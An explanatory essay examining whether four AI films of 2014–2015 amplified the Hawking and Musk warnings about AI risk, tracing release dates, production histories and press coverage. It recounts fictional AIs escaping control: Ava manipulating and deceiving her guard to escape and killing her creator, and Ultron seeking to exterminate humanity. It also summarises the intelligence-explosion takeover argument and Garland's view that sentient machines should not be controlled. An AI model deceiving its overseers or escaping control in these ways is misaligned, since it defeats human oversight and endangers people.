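# The AI films of 2014–2015 and the Hawking and Musk warnings

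## The films, the warnings and the question

Four widely discussed films about artificial intelligence (AI) reached cinemas between April 2014 and May 2015: *Transcendence*, *Ex Machina*, *Chappie* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Over roughly the same months, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, publicly warned several times that AI could threaten humanity. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that a handful of scientists and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had set up the previous March, published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI safe and beneficial. Journalists sometimes covered the films and the warnings in the same story.

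The films may have enlarged this first mainstream wave of coverage of AI risk, or they may only have given journalists an occasion for stories that had other causes. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing when each film opened, who warned of what, and what else was happening in AI at the time.

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, including scientific creativity and social skill. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, so a bad accident or a wave of layoffs does not qualify. A news hook is a current event that gives a journalist a reason to run a story now. An editor may have known for years that some philosophers worry about AI but have had no reason to run a story about it until a film opened or a famous physicist gave an interview.

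### The four films

*Transcendence*, the cinematographer Wally Pfister's first film as director, stars Johnny Depp as the AI researcher Will Caster. After an anti-technology terrorist shoots Caster with a polonium-laced bullet, his wife copies his mind into a quantum computer and connects it to the internet. The machine heals the sick and cleans up pollution, but it can also take control of the people it has treated. Government agents and terrorists together kill it with a computer virus that also wrecks the world's networks. The danger in the film is the uploaded mind of a trusted man, which becomes too powerful to control.

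In *Ex Machina*, written and directed by Alex Garland, a young programmer named Caleb wins a week at the remote house of his employer, Nathan, who wants him to judge whether a humanoid robot, Ava, really thinks. Nathan keeps Ava locked in, and he later admits that the real test was whether she could get Caleb to help her escape. She succeeds, kills Nathan, leaves Caleb trapped in the house and disappears into a city crowd. The danger in the film is a captive machine that escapes by manipulating the feelings of the person guarding it.

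In Neill Blomkamp's *Chappie*, robots police a crime-ridden Johannesburg. Their designer loads an experimental mind into a damaged robot, and the gangsters who have kidnapped him keep it and name it Chappie. Chappie wakes up as timid as a small child, and the gangsters teach it to steal cars. The danger is that a machine that learns like a child takes on the character of whoever brings it up. The film's heaviest weapon has no mind, and a jealous human engineer drives it by remote control.

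Joss Whedon's *Avengers: Age of Ultron* is a sequel in a long superhero series. Two of its heroes, Tony Stark and Bruce Banner, secretly use an AI found in a captured sceptre to complete Ultron, a planetary defence program. Once active, Ultron concludes that saving the Earth means eradicating humanity, and tries to crash a flying city into the ground.

All four stories center on loss of control, the worry that people will be unable to direct or stop a powerful AI system. They otherwise have less in common than the grouping suggests. *Transcendence* depicts superintelligence most plainly. Only Ultron pursues an existential catastrophe, the extermination of humanity, and *Avengers* did not necessarily make people think about AI research. Newman (2015), reviewing *Avengers* for the British Film Institute, writes mostly about the demands of the franchise and treats Ultron as one more robot villain.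 Atkinson (2014), reviewing *Transcendence* for the same publisher, saw the film as topical, but the topic was the internet and how much privacy and free time people had surrendered to it.

Reviews from the period also mentioned other films. The review *Chappie* (Szollosy, 2015), written for the British Psychological Society, described a busy year for robot films and listed *Big Hero 6* and the forthcoming *Terminator Genisys* alongside three of the four. *Film of the week* (Kemp), a review of *Ex Machina*, placed it after *Her*, Spike Jonze's film about a man in love with his operating system, and mentioned *The Imitation Game*, which had just brought Alan Turing to a large audience. A rise in coverage that coincides with one of the four openings may therefore be due to another film.

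### Openings and warnings in order

The table lists British and American openings in separate rows where they differ. It gives only the month where the day is less certain than the month.

| Date | Films | Warnings and other events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | | Google buys the London AI company DeepMind |
| March 2014 | | Founding of the Future of Life Institute |
| 18 April 2014 | *Transcendence* opens in the US | |
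| By 22 April 2014 | | The Hawking essay appears in the Huffington Post |
| 25 April 2014 | *Transcendence* opens in the UK | |
| 1 May 2014 | | The Hawking essay appears in The Independent |
| June 2014 | | Musk speaks about AI on the business channel CNBC |
| Summer 2014 | | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* comes out |
| August 2014 | | Musk recommends the book on Twitter |
| October 2014 | | Musk answers a question about AI at MIT |
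| 2 December 2014 | | News outlets report Hawking's BBC interview |
| 16 December 2014 | *Ex Machina* has a preview in London | |
| 12 January 2015 | | The open letter becomes public |
| January 2015 | | Musk gives the Future of Life Institute $10 million |
| 21 January 2015 | *Ex Machina* opens in the UK | |
| 6 March 2015 | *Chappie* opens in the US and the UK | |
| 10 April 2015 | *Ex Machina* opens in the US | |
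| 23 April 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* opens in the UK | |
| 1 May 2015 | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* opens in the US | |
| July 2015 | | The weapons letter calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons |

Hawking wrote the opinion piece with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and it ran twice. The Huffington Post version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), begins with *Transcendence* arriving in cinemas "this weekend", which ties it to the American opening. A blogger had already reposted it on Tuesday 22 April. The Independent ran the other version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), after the film had been showing in Britain for six days.

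Most of the remaining warnings arose from events unrelated to films. Musk spoke in a television interview, then commented on a book, then answered a question at a university event, where he guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat. Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race in an interview about the new software that helped him communicate. The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?* explains that this software predicted his next word from his earlier ones, much as a phone does. The Future of Life Institute first circulated its open letter among researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of January 2015, and released it to the public on the 12th.

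Sources disagree on a few of the release dates. Fyvie's *Ex Machina* (2015), a review for The Skinny, gives Wednesday 21 January for the film's British opening, while Jolin's *Ex Machina Review*, for Empire, gives Friday 23 January. Films in Britain customarily open on Fridays, so the listings probably follow different conventions. Newman's date for *Avengers*, Thursday 23 April, is a day ahead of some other listings. For *Chappie*, both GamesRadar+ and Cameron-Wilson give 6 March, the same day as the American opening. These differences would not affect a monthly count of news stories, but a daily count would have to allow for them.

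Confusing the two letters of 2015 would be a more serious mistake. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a survey of the British press, writes that the year began with Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists demanding a ban on autonomous weapons. But the Sunday Times report she quotes is dated 2 August and is about the July weapons letter. The January letter asked for research and did not call for a ban. Moving the weapons letter to January would put a stronger warning close to the British opening of *Ex Machina* and remove the only large warning that came after all four films had opened.

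### What else was going on

People had reasons unrelated to Hollywood to write about AI in 2014. Google bought DeepMind, a company that builds programs that learn from experience, about three months before *Transcendence* opened. DeepMind also had ties to the people who gave the warnings. Musk had been an early investor, and in June he told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on AI. The company's founders later signed the open letter.

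Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had worked on existential risk for years before *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* was published. The book describes how an intelligence far beyond human level might arise, how it might escape its makers' control and what they might do to prevent that. It clearly influenced at least one warning, since Musk recommended it in his August tweet and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The tweet has no comparable link to a film.

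Consumer technology also drew attention to AI. The Hawking essay listed self-driving cars, a computer's victory at the quiz show Jeopardy! and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana, and described them as products of an arms race between technology companies. The University of Georgia Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave a similar explanation in its winter newsletter, in *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015). Its staff wrote that there had been no grand theoretical breakthrough in 2014, but speech understanding, machine translation and image recognition had reached consumer products while Google and Facebook were buying AI and robotics firms, and the public noticed all at once.

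That newsletter is useful evidence because its writers were trying to explain the burst of attention while it was happening. They credited Musk's October remarks at MIT with setting off the flurry of articles, thought the press had amplified the worry, and discussed the Hawking essay, the BBC interview, the open letter, Bostrom's book, Bill Gates's statement of concern and the Doomsday Clock. (In January 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the clock two minutes closer to midnight, mainly over climate change and nuclear weapons, and listed AI among the emerging threats.) They did not name any of the four films, even when discussing the essay that opens with *Transcendence*. But they were AI academics in Georgia, writing before three of the films had opened in the United States, and they may not have thought a film worth mentioning.

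They did not share the alarm either. In their informal survey, 32% of the little over 70 students, staff and associates who answered thought AI would at some point pose a significant threat to human existence. Nine of the 11 current or former faculty members thought it would not.

The warnings also came from people who already knew one another's work. Cambridge had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from 2012, which Nerlich recalls some tabloids calling the centre for Terminator studies. Five days after the essay ran in The Independent, Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophy faculty that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the centre's advisory board. At the end of the essay, Hawking, Russell and colleagues referred readers to four research groups, including the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, which Musk, Hawking, Russell and Bostrom all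 advised. These connections can explain why several eminent people spoke up within nine months of each other, but not why newspapers printed what they said, and a film might still have helped with that.

### Four possible answers

**Amplification** is the claim that the films produced coverage or concern that would not otherwise have existed. If it is right, coverage of AI risk should rise in each country when a film opens there. For *Ex Machina*, that means late January 2015 in Britain and April in the United States. Total coverage should also rise. If an editor runs a feature on superintelligence in April because of a film, but would otherwise have run it in June, the film has changed only the date. A peak at an opening followed by a matching dip would therefore count against amplification, or at least against any lasting kind.

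The **shared hook** answer is that the films and warnings had separate or common earlier causes, and journalists merely put them together. If so, we would expect coverage to follow the warnings and use films as illustration, and almost any film would do, including an old one. Audioboom's *Could Artificial Intelligence signal the end of the human race?* (2014), a broadcast item on Hawking's BBC interview, began with *Terminator*, a thirty-year-old film, seven weeks before *Ex Machina* opened in Britain.

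A **reverse influence** would mean that the warnings publicised the films. In that case, reviews and advertising should mention Hawking and Musk more for the 2015 films than for *Transcendence*, which opened before almost everything in the right-hand column of the table. Some reviews fit this explanation. City AM's *Film review* of *Ex Machina* opens with Hawking and Musk and calls the film timely because of them, and Kemp explains the film's appeal partly through Hawking's recent warning. But critics may mention the warnings simply to open a review, which doesn't show that the warnings sold tickets. If the influence ran only in this direction, the films would have added nothing to the coverage of AI risk.

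The last possibility is **distortion**, in which films changed what was said but not how much. The number of stories would stay level when a film opened, but their content would shift towards robots and rebellion and away from, say, privacy or jobs. The twelve-page research document that accompanied the open letter provides a baseline for comparison. It covers labour markets, privacy, autonomous weapons and the control of AI systems, and only at the end discusses an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves beyond human ability. Stories about the letter that dwelt on that last topic would fit distortion, but Hawking's BBC interview could explain them equally well, because he had described runaway self-improvement six weeks earlier. Evidence for distortion would need to show the particular danger in a film appearing in the news when that film opened, such as uploaded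 minds in April 2014.

More than one of these could be true. A film might prompt a few extra stories and change the rest, and the effect could differ between *Transcendence* and *Avengers*.

The dates help to separate the answers in some months but not others. April and early May 2014 are nearly useless, because the film and the essay came out together and the essay's first sentence was about the film. January 2015 in Britain is not much better, because the open letter, Musk's gift, the Doomsday Clock and *Ex Machina* all came that month. Between May and mid-January, however, none of the four films opened in either country, while Musk spoke out three times and Hawking once. If coverage peaked in October and December 2014, the films can hardly have been the cause. From February to June 2015, three films opened and the table lists no warnings, so a rise then would be hard to explain by warnings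 alone.

Opening days are only a rough guide to when a film is in the news, though, because studios advertise for weeks before a release. The trailer for *Chappie* came out on 4 November 2014, between Musk's remarks at MIT and Hawking's interview. The best date for a test is probably 10 April 2015, when *Ex Machina* opened in the United States to strong reviews, almost three months after the open letter. But American journalists had been able to read British reviews since January and to see the film at the South by Southwest festival in March, and *Avengers* opened three weeks later.

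## When the films were made and who had a hand in them

The Hawking essay came out in April 2014, and Musk made his remarks on CNBC in June. Garland told O'Sullivan, in an interview that ran in the New Zealand Herald, that a film usually takes roughly three years to make, and the four films' schedules are broadly consistent with that. By the end of April 2014, *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Garland and Blomkamp had finished their main shoots, and Whedon was in the second month of his.

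| Film | Where the idea came from | Script | Main shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendence* | Jack Paglen's talks with his wife, a computer scientist | With a production company by March 2012 | 62 days from June 2013 |
| *Ex Machina* | Garland's reading about consciousness, before 2012 | Out for checking in 2013 | Six weeks from 15 July 2013 |
| *Chappie* | Blomkamp's short film *Tetra Vaal*, 2003 or 2004 | Two weeks' work while Blomkamp was making *Elysium* (2013) | October 2013 to February 2014 |
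| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | A Marvel Comics villain of 1968 | Outline in December 2012, draft by April 2013 | March to August 2014 |

### Four ideas older than the warnings

Before *Transcendence*, Paglen had written only dark comedies. His wife was working on software that processes ordinary language, and he enjoyed spending time with her friends. He began to wonder what would happen if a person uploaded his own mind instead of building a thinking machine. According to the Motion Picture Association's *A Silicon God* (2014), he thought about the idea for several years and started work in earnest after a producer friend, Annie Marter, called to ask him about the Singularity, the moment when machines are supposed to overtake human intelligence.

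Alcon Entertainment had taken on *Transcendence* by March 2012, and the director Christopher Nolan joined as an executive producer that June. In December the script appeared on the Black List, an annual list of the unproduced screenplays that people in Hollywood like most. Backstage's *Black List Names Top Unproduced Screenplays of 2012* (2012) reported that the film was already moving forward with Nolan, Depp and Pfister. The plot was also in place by then. Gizmodo's *2012's List of Best Unproduced Screenplays* describes a dying scientist who uploads his consciousness into the internet and fights people opposed to a singularity. Prisco (2014), in *Transcendence" A Movie Review*, compared the finished film with a script that had circulated online and found only minor changes. But Pfister wrote eight uncredited drafts of his own, so how much we can conclude from that comparison depends on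 which draft had leaked.

Garland's *Ex Machina* grew out of an argument with a friend who knew a good deal about neuroscience and held that no machine could ever be conscious. Garland disliked the idea on instinct and started reading so that he could keep up. He told Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that the film came to him while he was trying to follow a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Shanahan proposes treating consciousness as a physical matter until some metaphysical obstacle turns up, and he doubts one will. Garland was preparing *Dredd* (2012) at the time, and he wrote the idea down and put it aside. In the same interview he said he had been working on *Ex Machina* for about 15 years, but Shanahan's book was published in 2010, so he must have been counting the interest that led him to it.

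Blomkamp has described *Chappie* as "basically based" on *Tetra Vaal*, his short film about a police robot in Johannesburg. The robot manufacturer in the feature is named after the short. He made two more shorts about thinking robots, in 2005 and 2006, before he and Terri Tatchell wrote the feature.

Ultron is the oldest of the four by decades. Disney announced an *Avengers* sequel in May 2012, and by August it had hired Whedon and set the American release for 1 May 2015. Whedon revealed the title at the San Diego Comic-Con in July 2013. In the comics a scientist named Hank Pym builds Ultron, but the director Edgar Wright was already using Pym in *Ant-Man*, and Whedon also thought the Avengers should be responsible for their own enemy. He had Stark and Banner build Ultron instead. The part of the film closest to the worry about AI research, in which brilliant men secretly switch on something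 they cannot control, therefore came in good part from Marvel's decisions about which film would use which character.

These dates show that the 2014 warnings did not cause the films. The warnings could have changed a line or two at most, since Blomkamp reshot some material in Canada in April 2014 and Whedon was still filming when Musk spoke to CNBC.

Some of the older ideas behind the warnings did reach the filmmakers. Marter called Paglen about the Singularity, and Garland's reading included Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who made the term popular. The Hawking essay, published two years after Alcon took on Paglen's project, rests on the closely related idea of runaway self-improvement. *Transcendence*, at least, shares with the essay a source that dates from well before 2012.

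The warnings could more easily have influenced how the studios marketed the films, since three of the four opened after Musk and Hawking had spoken. But the best-documented advertising for *Ex Machina* did not draw on them. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2015, users of the dating app Tinder matched with a profile of Ava, who chatted with them and then sent them to an Instagram account for the film. The campaign relied on Ava's charm rather than the danger shown in the film.

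### Musk on the set

Musk knew about *Transcendence* long before he warned anyone about AI in public. Brown's *Story of Elon Musk & Johnny Depp Getting A Speeding Ticket* repeats an account Depp gave to The Sun. Pfister introduced the two men when Musk visited the set, and Musk took Depp, Pfister, Rebecca Hall and Paul Bettany for a drive in a Tesla. A police officer stopped the car and found Bettany sitting on Depp's lap. Despite the headline, the officer let them off with a warning. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk And Johnny Depp Once Got Nailed For Speeding* tells the same story, but both sites took it from Transport Evolved, so both reports rely on Depp's account alone.

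Musk also appears in *Transcendence*. Vice's *A Two Minute Montage of Elon Musk's Hollywood Cameos* describes him as briefly visible, sitting quietly and listening to Bettany. The scene is the conference where Will Caster speaks shortly before the shooting. Filmographies list Musk as playing himself, which can suggest that the film credits him, but the cast list on the film site Elm Land marks him as uncredited. Elm Land is a weak source. It also lists an uncredited John McCarthy, and if that is the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", he could appear only in old footage, because he died in 2011. Musk is credited in an earlier film, *Iron Man 2* (2010), as Snopes confirmed by watching it. In that film he tells Tony Stark, the character who later builds Ultron, that he has an idea for an electric jet.

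The shoot began in June 2013, so the visit took place roughly a year before the CNBC interview. Nobody reports any conversation about AI, and the anecdote reached the press as a story about a car. Musk had his own reasons to think about AI as an early investor in DeepMind. The visit shows only that he was on friendly terms with the director of *Transcendence*, and that he already had a connection to the film when reporters later put the two in the same story.

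### What the advisers contributed

Shortly before he started shooting, Pfister flew two Berkeley scientists, José Carmena and Michel Maharbiz, to his office in Los Angeles. Carmena studies the links between brains and machines, and Maharbiz works on very small devices. According to Zeitchik's *Transcendence raises concerns of the digital age*, they spent ten hours going through the script with him line by line. Maharbiz told Sloan Science and Film, a website about science in the cinema, that he had expected the film-makers to want a rubber stamp. Instead, he said, Pfister asked the two of them questions while his art and effects staff made things and brought them back for approval.

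Carmena named two main contributions, the apparatus that uploads Will's mind and the nanotechnology in the second half. Uploading a mind would mean opening the skull, so the advisers designed an apparatus that looked invasive but would still let the film keep an American PG-13 rating. They also corrected the scientists' dialogue. The plot was already settled when they did this work, which concerned the film's look and sound.

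Pfister and his advisers gave very different accounts of the science. He told the Dallas Observer (*Transcendence Director Wally Pfister Doesn’t Want Immortality (Neither Does Johnny Depp)*) that he had gone to MIT and Berkeley to ask whether a human mind could be uploaded and whether it would keep its emotions, and that the overwhelming answer was "I don't see why not". Carmena said he didn't know whether even a monkey's brain could be uploaded. His laboratory records neural activity and translates it into an intention, such as moving a cursor, and he saw a huge leap from there to uploading consciousness. Maharbiz pointed out that the film's solar panels rebuild themselves so fast that they break the laws of thermodynamics. He was also amused that a vast sentient machine could send itself to a satellite in about half a minute when he couldn't download a YouTube clip in that time.

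Neither adviser was alarmed about AI. Carmena thought too little was known about machine consciousness to worry about it. Maharbiz found the film fairly benign because "in the end the machine wasn't so bad". We would expect gloomier views from them if they had belonged to the same circle as Hawking and his co-authors. Russell, one of the co-authors, worked at the same university as both advisers, but neither Zeitchik nor the advisers mention him having any part in the film.

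On 9 May 2014, three weeks after the American opening, Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014) had Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch on the radio as guest critics of *Transcendence*, and they discussed what worried them about advanced AI. Koch had a small earlier connection with the production. Kenber's *Trancendence Press Conference Interview* (2014) reports that Bettany, one of the film's actors, had visited Koch at Caltech to ask how far-fetched the story was. Koch replied "30 years", which Bettany called a terrifying thought. These links are thin, and Russell, who co-wrote the Hawking essay, appeared on the programme too late to affect the film.

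Shanahan, the main adviser on *Ex Machina*, influenced the film mostly through his book, before the screenplay existed. He told Smith this in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, adding that he had caused only a few tiny changes to the script. Imperial College London's *DoC Academic advises top film director for "Ex Machina" Sci-Fi film* reports that Garland credited the book with crystallising his thinking. The two men were not in touch until 2013, when Garland emailed to ask whether the script was coherent to someone in the field, and it was, as Shanahan told Holmes in *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan*.

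Much later Garland invited Shanahan to see some footage and asked him to write the code that Caleb types on screen and hide an allusion to the book in it. Anyone who runs the code gets the book's ISBN.

One change to the script was larger than Shanahan's modest account suggests. In the Turing test, a judge must decide whether an unseen party is a person or a machine. One of the readers Garland called his challengers objected that a judge who can see Ava's transparent torso is not running that test. Garland then wrote a speech that acknowledges this and changes the question to whether Ava is conscious. He did not name the reader, who may not have been Shanahan. The film had a second consultant, the geneticist and broadcaster Adam Rutherford, and Garland also mentioned "a couple of other people" who checked the script. He wanted such readers because he regretted never having the science of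 his earlier film *Sunshine* properly checked.

Shanahan later helped publicise *Ex Machina* at special screenings, on panels and in interviews, which he valued as a chance to talk to the public about AI and robotics. LAist's *Cognitive robotics mastermind inspired 'Ex Machina' film* reports that he stressed at the American opening that discussions of AI are highly theoretical. The film clearly led to media discussion of AI that would not otherwise have taken place, at least not with him or that week. It is less clear whether it added to discussion of the *risk* of AI, since his own subject was consciousness. Also, when Smith asked what film he would propose, he suggested one that showed people and AI living in harmony.

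By 2017 Murray Shanahan was also working at DeepMind, but Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017) still introduced him by his role in the film. He is one of the few participants to have looked back on it since Google renamed its AI laboratory Google DeepMind in 2023. The running order of The Human Podcast's *Who is Google DeepMind Scientist / Ex Machina Advisor, Murray Shanahan?* gives about three minutes to the making of the film, then moves on to what it taught him and whether it is realistic. For the tenth anniversary of *Transcendence*, Britt (2024) wrote *Johnny Depp’s Worst Sci-Fi Movie*, a critic's essay without interviews, which concludes that any prescience in the film was coincidental. The evidence on motives therefore comes almost entirely from interviews the makers gave while they were promoting the films.

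### What the directors said prompted them

Pfister talked mostly about phones. In the Dallas Observer interview he mimed injecting his iPhone into a vein and complained that such devices addict people while extracting information from them. He also wanted to make a chiller like the 1970s ones he loved, such as *Westworld* and *Soylent Green*. He told the Georgia State Signal that *Transcendence* was not strictly about AI, because the machine holds a human mind. Paglen saw the science as the backdrop to a love story about a woman whose husband becomes less and less human, and he said at the press conference that he had gone back to *Frankenstein* and the many stories like it. Whedon also compared Ultron to *Frankenstein*, according to Den of Geek's *Ultron and the meaning of robots and AI in modern sci-fi movies*. Blomkamp started from his own short film.

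Garland had thought about AI more than the others, and he disagreed with Hawking and Musk. He told NPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in 'Ex Machina'* (2015) that he had seen a lot of anxiety about AI "floating around" and had wanted to address it partly because he thought it misplaced. He sympathized with Ava, whom he saw as a prisoner acting as a prisoner would, and he told O'Sullivan that he meant the film to be on the machine's side. When Scientific American's interviewer suggested that the film shows we could not control AI, Garland answered that a sentient machine has rights and we shouldn't be trying to control it. He then brought up the open letter himself and said that its aim of making AI systems do what we want made him uncomfortable if the systems were self-aware. He therefore knew of the letter by April 2015, but his film had been finished long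 before then.

None of these explanations includes a fear that AI will wipe out humanity, which makes it harder to treat the films as cinema's version of the warnings.

Garland told the website io9, in remarks quoted by Den of Geek, that the subject was in the zeitgeist. He had noticed the run of films himself, and Den of Geek adds more, including *The Machine*, *Robot and Frank* and the remake of *RoboCop*. Garland reasoned that a breakthrough in AI about three years earlier would explain them, but there had been none, so he settled on the technology companies as the explanation. People do not understand their phones and laptops, he said, but feel that the devices understand a great deal about them. He told Scientific American that the AI films had nothing to do with AI and instead expressed an anxiety about surveillance.

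If he is right, the films and the warnings could share a cause in the growing power of a few technology companies. The Hawking essay described an arms race between those companies and cited their products. But Garland feared firms that collect personal data, and he did not share Hawking's and Musk's fear of machines that become too capable to control.

He was wrong about the breakthrough. In the autumn of 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and results like that set off the technology companies' race to buy AI firms. The breakthrough helps explain the warnings, since it led to Google's purchase of DeepMind and much of what the essay described. It cannot explain the films' origins, because by then Alcon already had *Transcendence* and Garland had written down the idea for *Ex Machina*.

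The four ideas also date from different times, which makes a common cause harder to argue for. They range from a 1968 comic to a thought Garland had around 2010. The films' backers agreed to pay for them in roughly 2012 and 2013, so a cultural mood would have to have influenced the financiers more than the writers. That is implausible for *Avengers*, because Disney wanted a sequel whoever the villain was. A small piece of direct evidence about *Ex Machina* also counts against it. Garland recalled that one person involved in the financing doubted audiences would believe a mobile phone could gather data about its owner, though the same person accepted the walking, talking robot. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance came after that, in June 2013, a few weeks before filming began.

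## The Hawking essay that was published twice

The 2014 warnings did not cause any of the four films, but the Hawking essay opens with one of them, *Transcendence*. Danielle Haynes of the news agency UPI called the whole essay "inspired by" the film in *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern* (3 May 2014), though the essay's history suggests otherwise.

### How the essay came about

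In *Life 3.0*, his book on the future of AI, Tegmark (2017) traces the essay to a brainstorming session at his house on 15 March 2014. About thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area came to this first meeting of the Future of Life Institute. They broadly agreed that its first major goal should be to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. Wilczek, a fellow MIT physicist, suggested starting with an opinion piece that would make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark then recruited Hawking and Russell. He had never met Russell, and the two first met in a Paris café that June, after the essay had come out twice.

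The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the piece, so Tegmark posted it on his blog at the Huffington Post. Arianna Huffington, who ran the site, emailed him that she was "thrilled to have it" and would put it at the top of the front page.

Almost five weeks before *Transcendence* opened, the group therefore decided to write an essay for its own reasons. Tegmark had also visited DeepMind's offices in late January, just after Google bought the company, and left feeling that it might succeed in building a general intelligence.

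Tegmark's account of placing the essay does not mention the film, so we can only infer why the authors chose it. Opinion editors like a news hook, and a Johnny Depp film about a superintelligent machine was due in cinemas just as the authors were looking for a publisher. Tegmark knew the film by the time he wrote *Life 3.0*. In the short story that opens the book, some of the engineers who own the first superintelligent machine remember that the AI in *Transcendence* made its first millions on the stock market.

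He does not say whether the drafts the newspapers rejected already began with the film. If they did, many editors turned the piece down despite that opening and Hawking's name. He also does not explain how the piece reached The Independent.

### The argument

Hawking and his co-authors cite recent progress, such as self-driving cars and phone assistants, and expect far greater advances in the coming decades. They argue that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnify that intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. They say that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but could also be the last if people do not learn to manage the dangers.

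The essay begins with near-term risks. Armies were considering weapons that choose their own targets, and the UN and Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty against them. For the medium term, the essay cites the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who expected AI to bring both great wealth and great dislocation.

The long-term argument begins with physics. A brain is an arrangement of particles that performs computations, and no physical law prevents some other arrangement from performing more advanced ones, so greater-than-human intelligence is physically possible.

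The next step comes from Irving Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the writer Vernor Vinge later called it a singularity.

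Hawking and his co-authors imagine AI outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand. In the short term, they write, AI's impact depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". If an alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they ask, would we reply that we'll leave the lights on? They think people are treating AI in roughly that way, with little serious research outside four non-profit institutes.

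Few scientists would dispute the point about physics, but it shows only that such machines are possible, not that anyone will build one soon. Good's step works only if each improvement is not so much harder than the last that the process stalls, a premise the essay leaves out. The essay also does not explain why a machine that could outwit people would act against them. Good treated this as an open question when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

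Tegmark filled that gap three years later in *Life 3.0*, where he wrote that the danger is competence, not malice. People who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam do not hate ants, and a very capable machine whose goals differ from ours might likewise harm us without hating us. The essay did not need this step because it recommends only research. Tegmark later argued that any non-negligible risk is enough to justify a modest investment in safety, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

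### What the film does in the essay

The essay mentions *Transcendence* three times. It opens by saying that, with the film in cinemas, it is tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and it calls this a potentially historic mistake. It later says that an explosive transition might play out differently from the one in the film, and then that Depp's character uses the word "transcendence" for what Vinge called the singularity.

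The essay never uses the film's plot as evidence. The film's machine begins as a copy of a dying man's mind, and the essay does not discuss copying minds. Its argument would be just as strong without the three mentions of the film. The essay uses the film to catch readers' attention, then asks them not to judge the subject by it.

The opening also implies that *Transcendence* could make people less concerned about AI by tempting them to dismiss intelligent machines as fiction, which is the opposite of amplification. The essay gives no evidence that anyone reasoned this way, though, and the sentence may just be a convenient way to begin.

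The Independent's headline attributes to Hawking, in quotation marks, a sentence that does not appear in the essay. In that sentence, *Transcendence* "looks at the implications of artificial intelligence" and we may not be taking AI seriously enough. The headline presents the film as a serious treatment of the subject, while in the essay's first lines it is an excuse for ignoring it.

### The two versions

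The texts are nearly the same, and apart from British spelling the changes are small.

| | Huffington Post, April 2014 | The Independent, 1 May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines" | Names Stephen Hawking and *Transcendence* |
| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
| Dismissing AI as fiction | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
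| Who should ask what to do | All of us, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | All of us |

These differences show which version a later writer used. Anyone who quotes Hawking on the "worst mistake in history" is using The Independent's version, directly or second hand.

The Huffington Post version spread mainly through blogs, a forum and the authors' institutions. The blogger who reposted *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* on 22 April remarked that Hawking seldom co-wrote opinion pieces, especially ones related to a blockbuster. Another blogger, Wei, quoted the essay's last paragraphs in *We should take Skynet seriously*, whose title refers to the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films. The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which three of the authors advised, posted a short notice, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*.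 MIT News listed the piece among its press clippings because Tegmark taught there.

The liveliest response was a long thread on the gaming forum CivFanatics, *Hawking et al*. Its posters argued over whether programmers could build in blocks on an AI's behaviour, whether keeping the machine off any network would help, and whether people would upload their minds before anyone built a thinking machine. Uploading is the subject of *Transcendence* but not of the essay, so the film may have shaped the discussion, though people who post in such threads may well have been interested in uploading for years.

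The Independent version became a news story within two days. UPI published Haynes's report, *Stephen Hawking: Dismissing artificial intelligence would be a mistake* (2014), on its own site. On 5 May TheBlaze published *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014), and Neatorama published Alex's *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Other coverage included TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* and, in the trade press, Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. On 11 May Payne's *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI* (2014), on the robotics site Robohub, linked to the essay. The political forum Democratic Underground had a thread on it, titled *Stephen Hawking*.

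All seven outlets put Hawking in the headline, and none mentioned *Transcendence* there. Five mentioned the film in their first lines, but TheBlaze and io9 did not. Editors evidently expected Hawking's name to attract readers.

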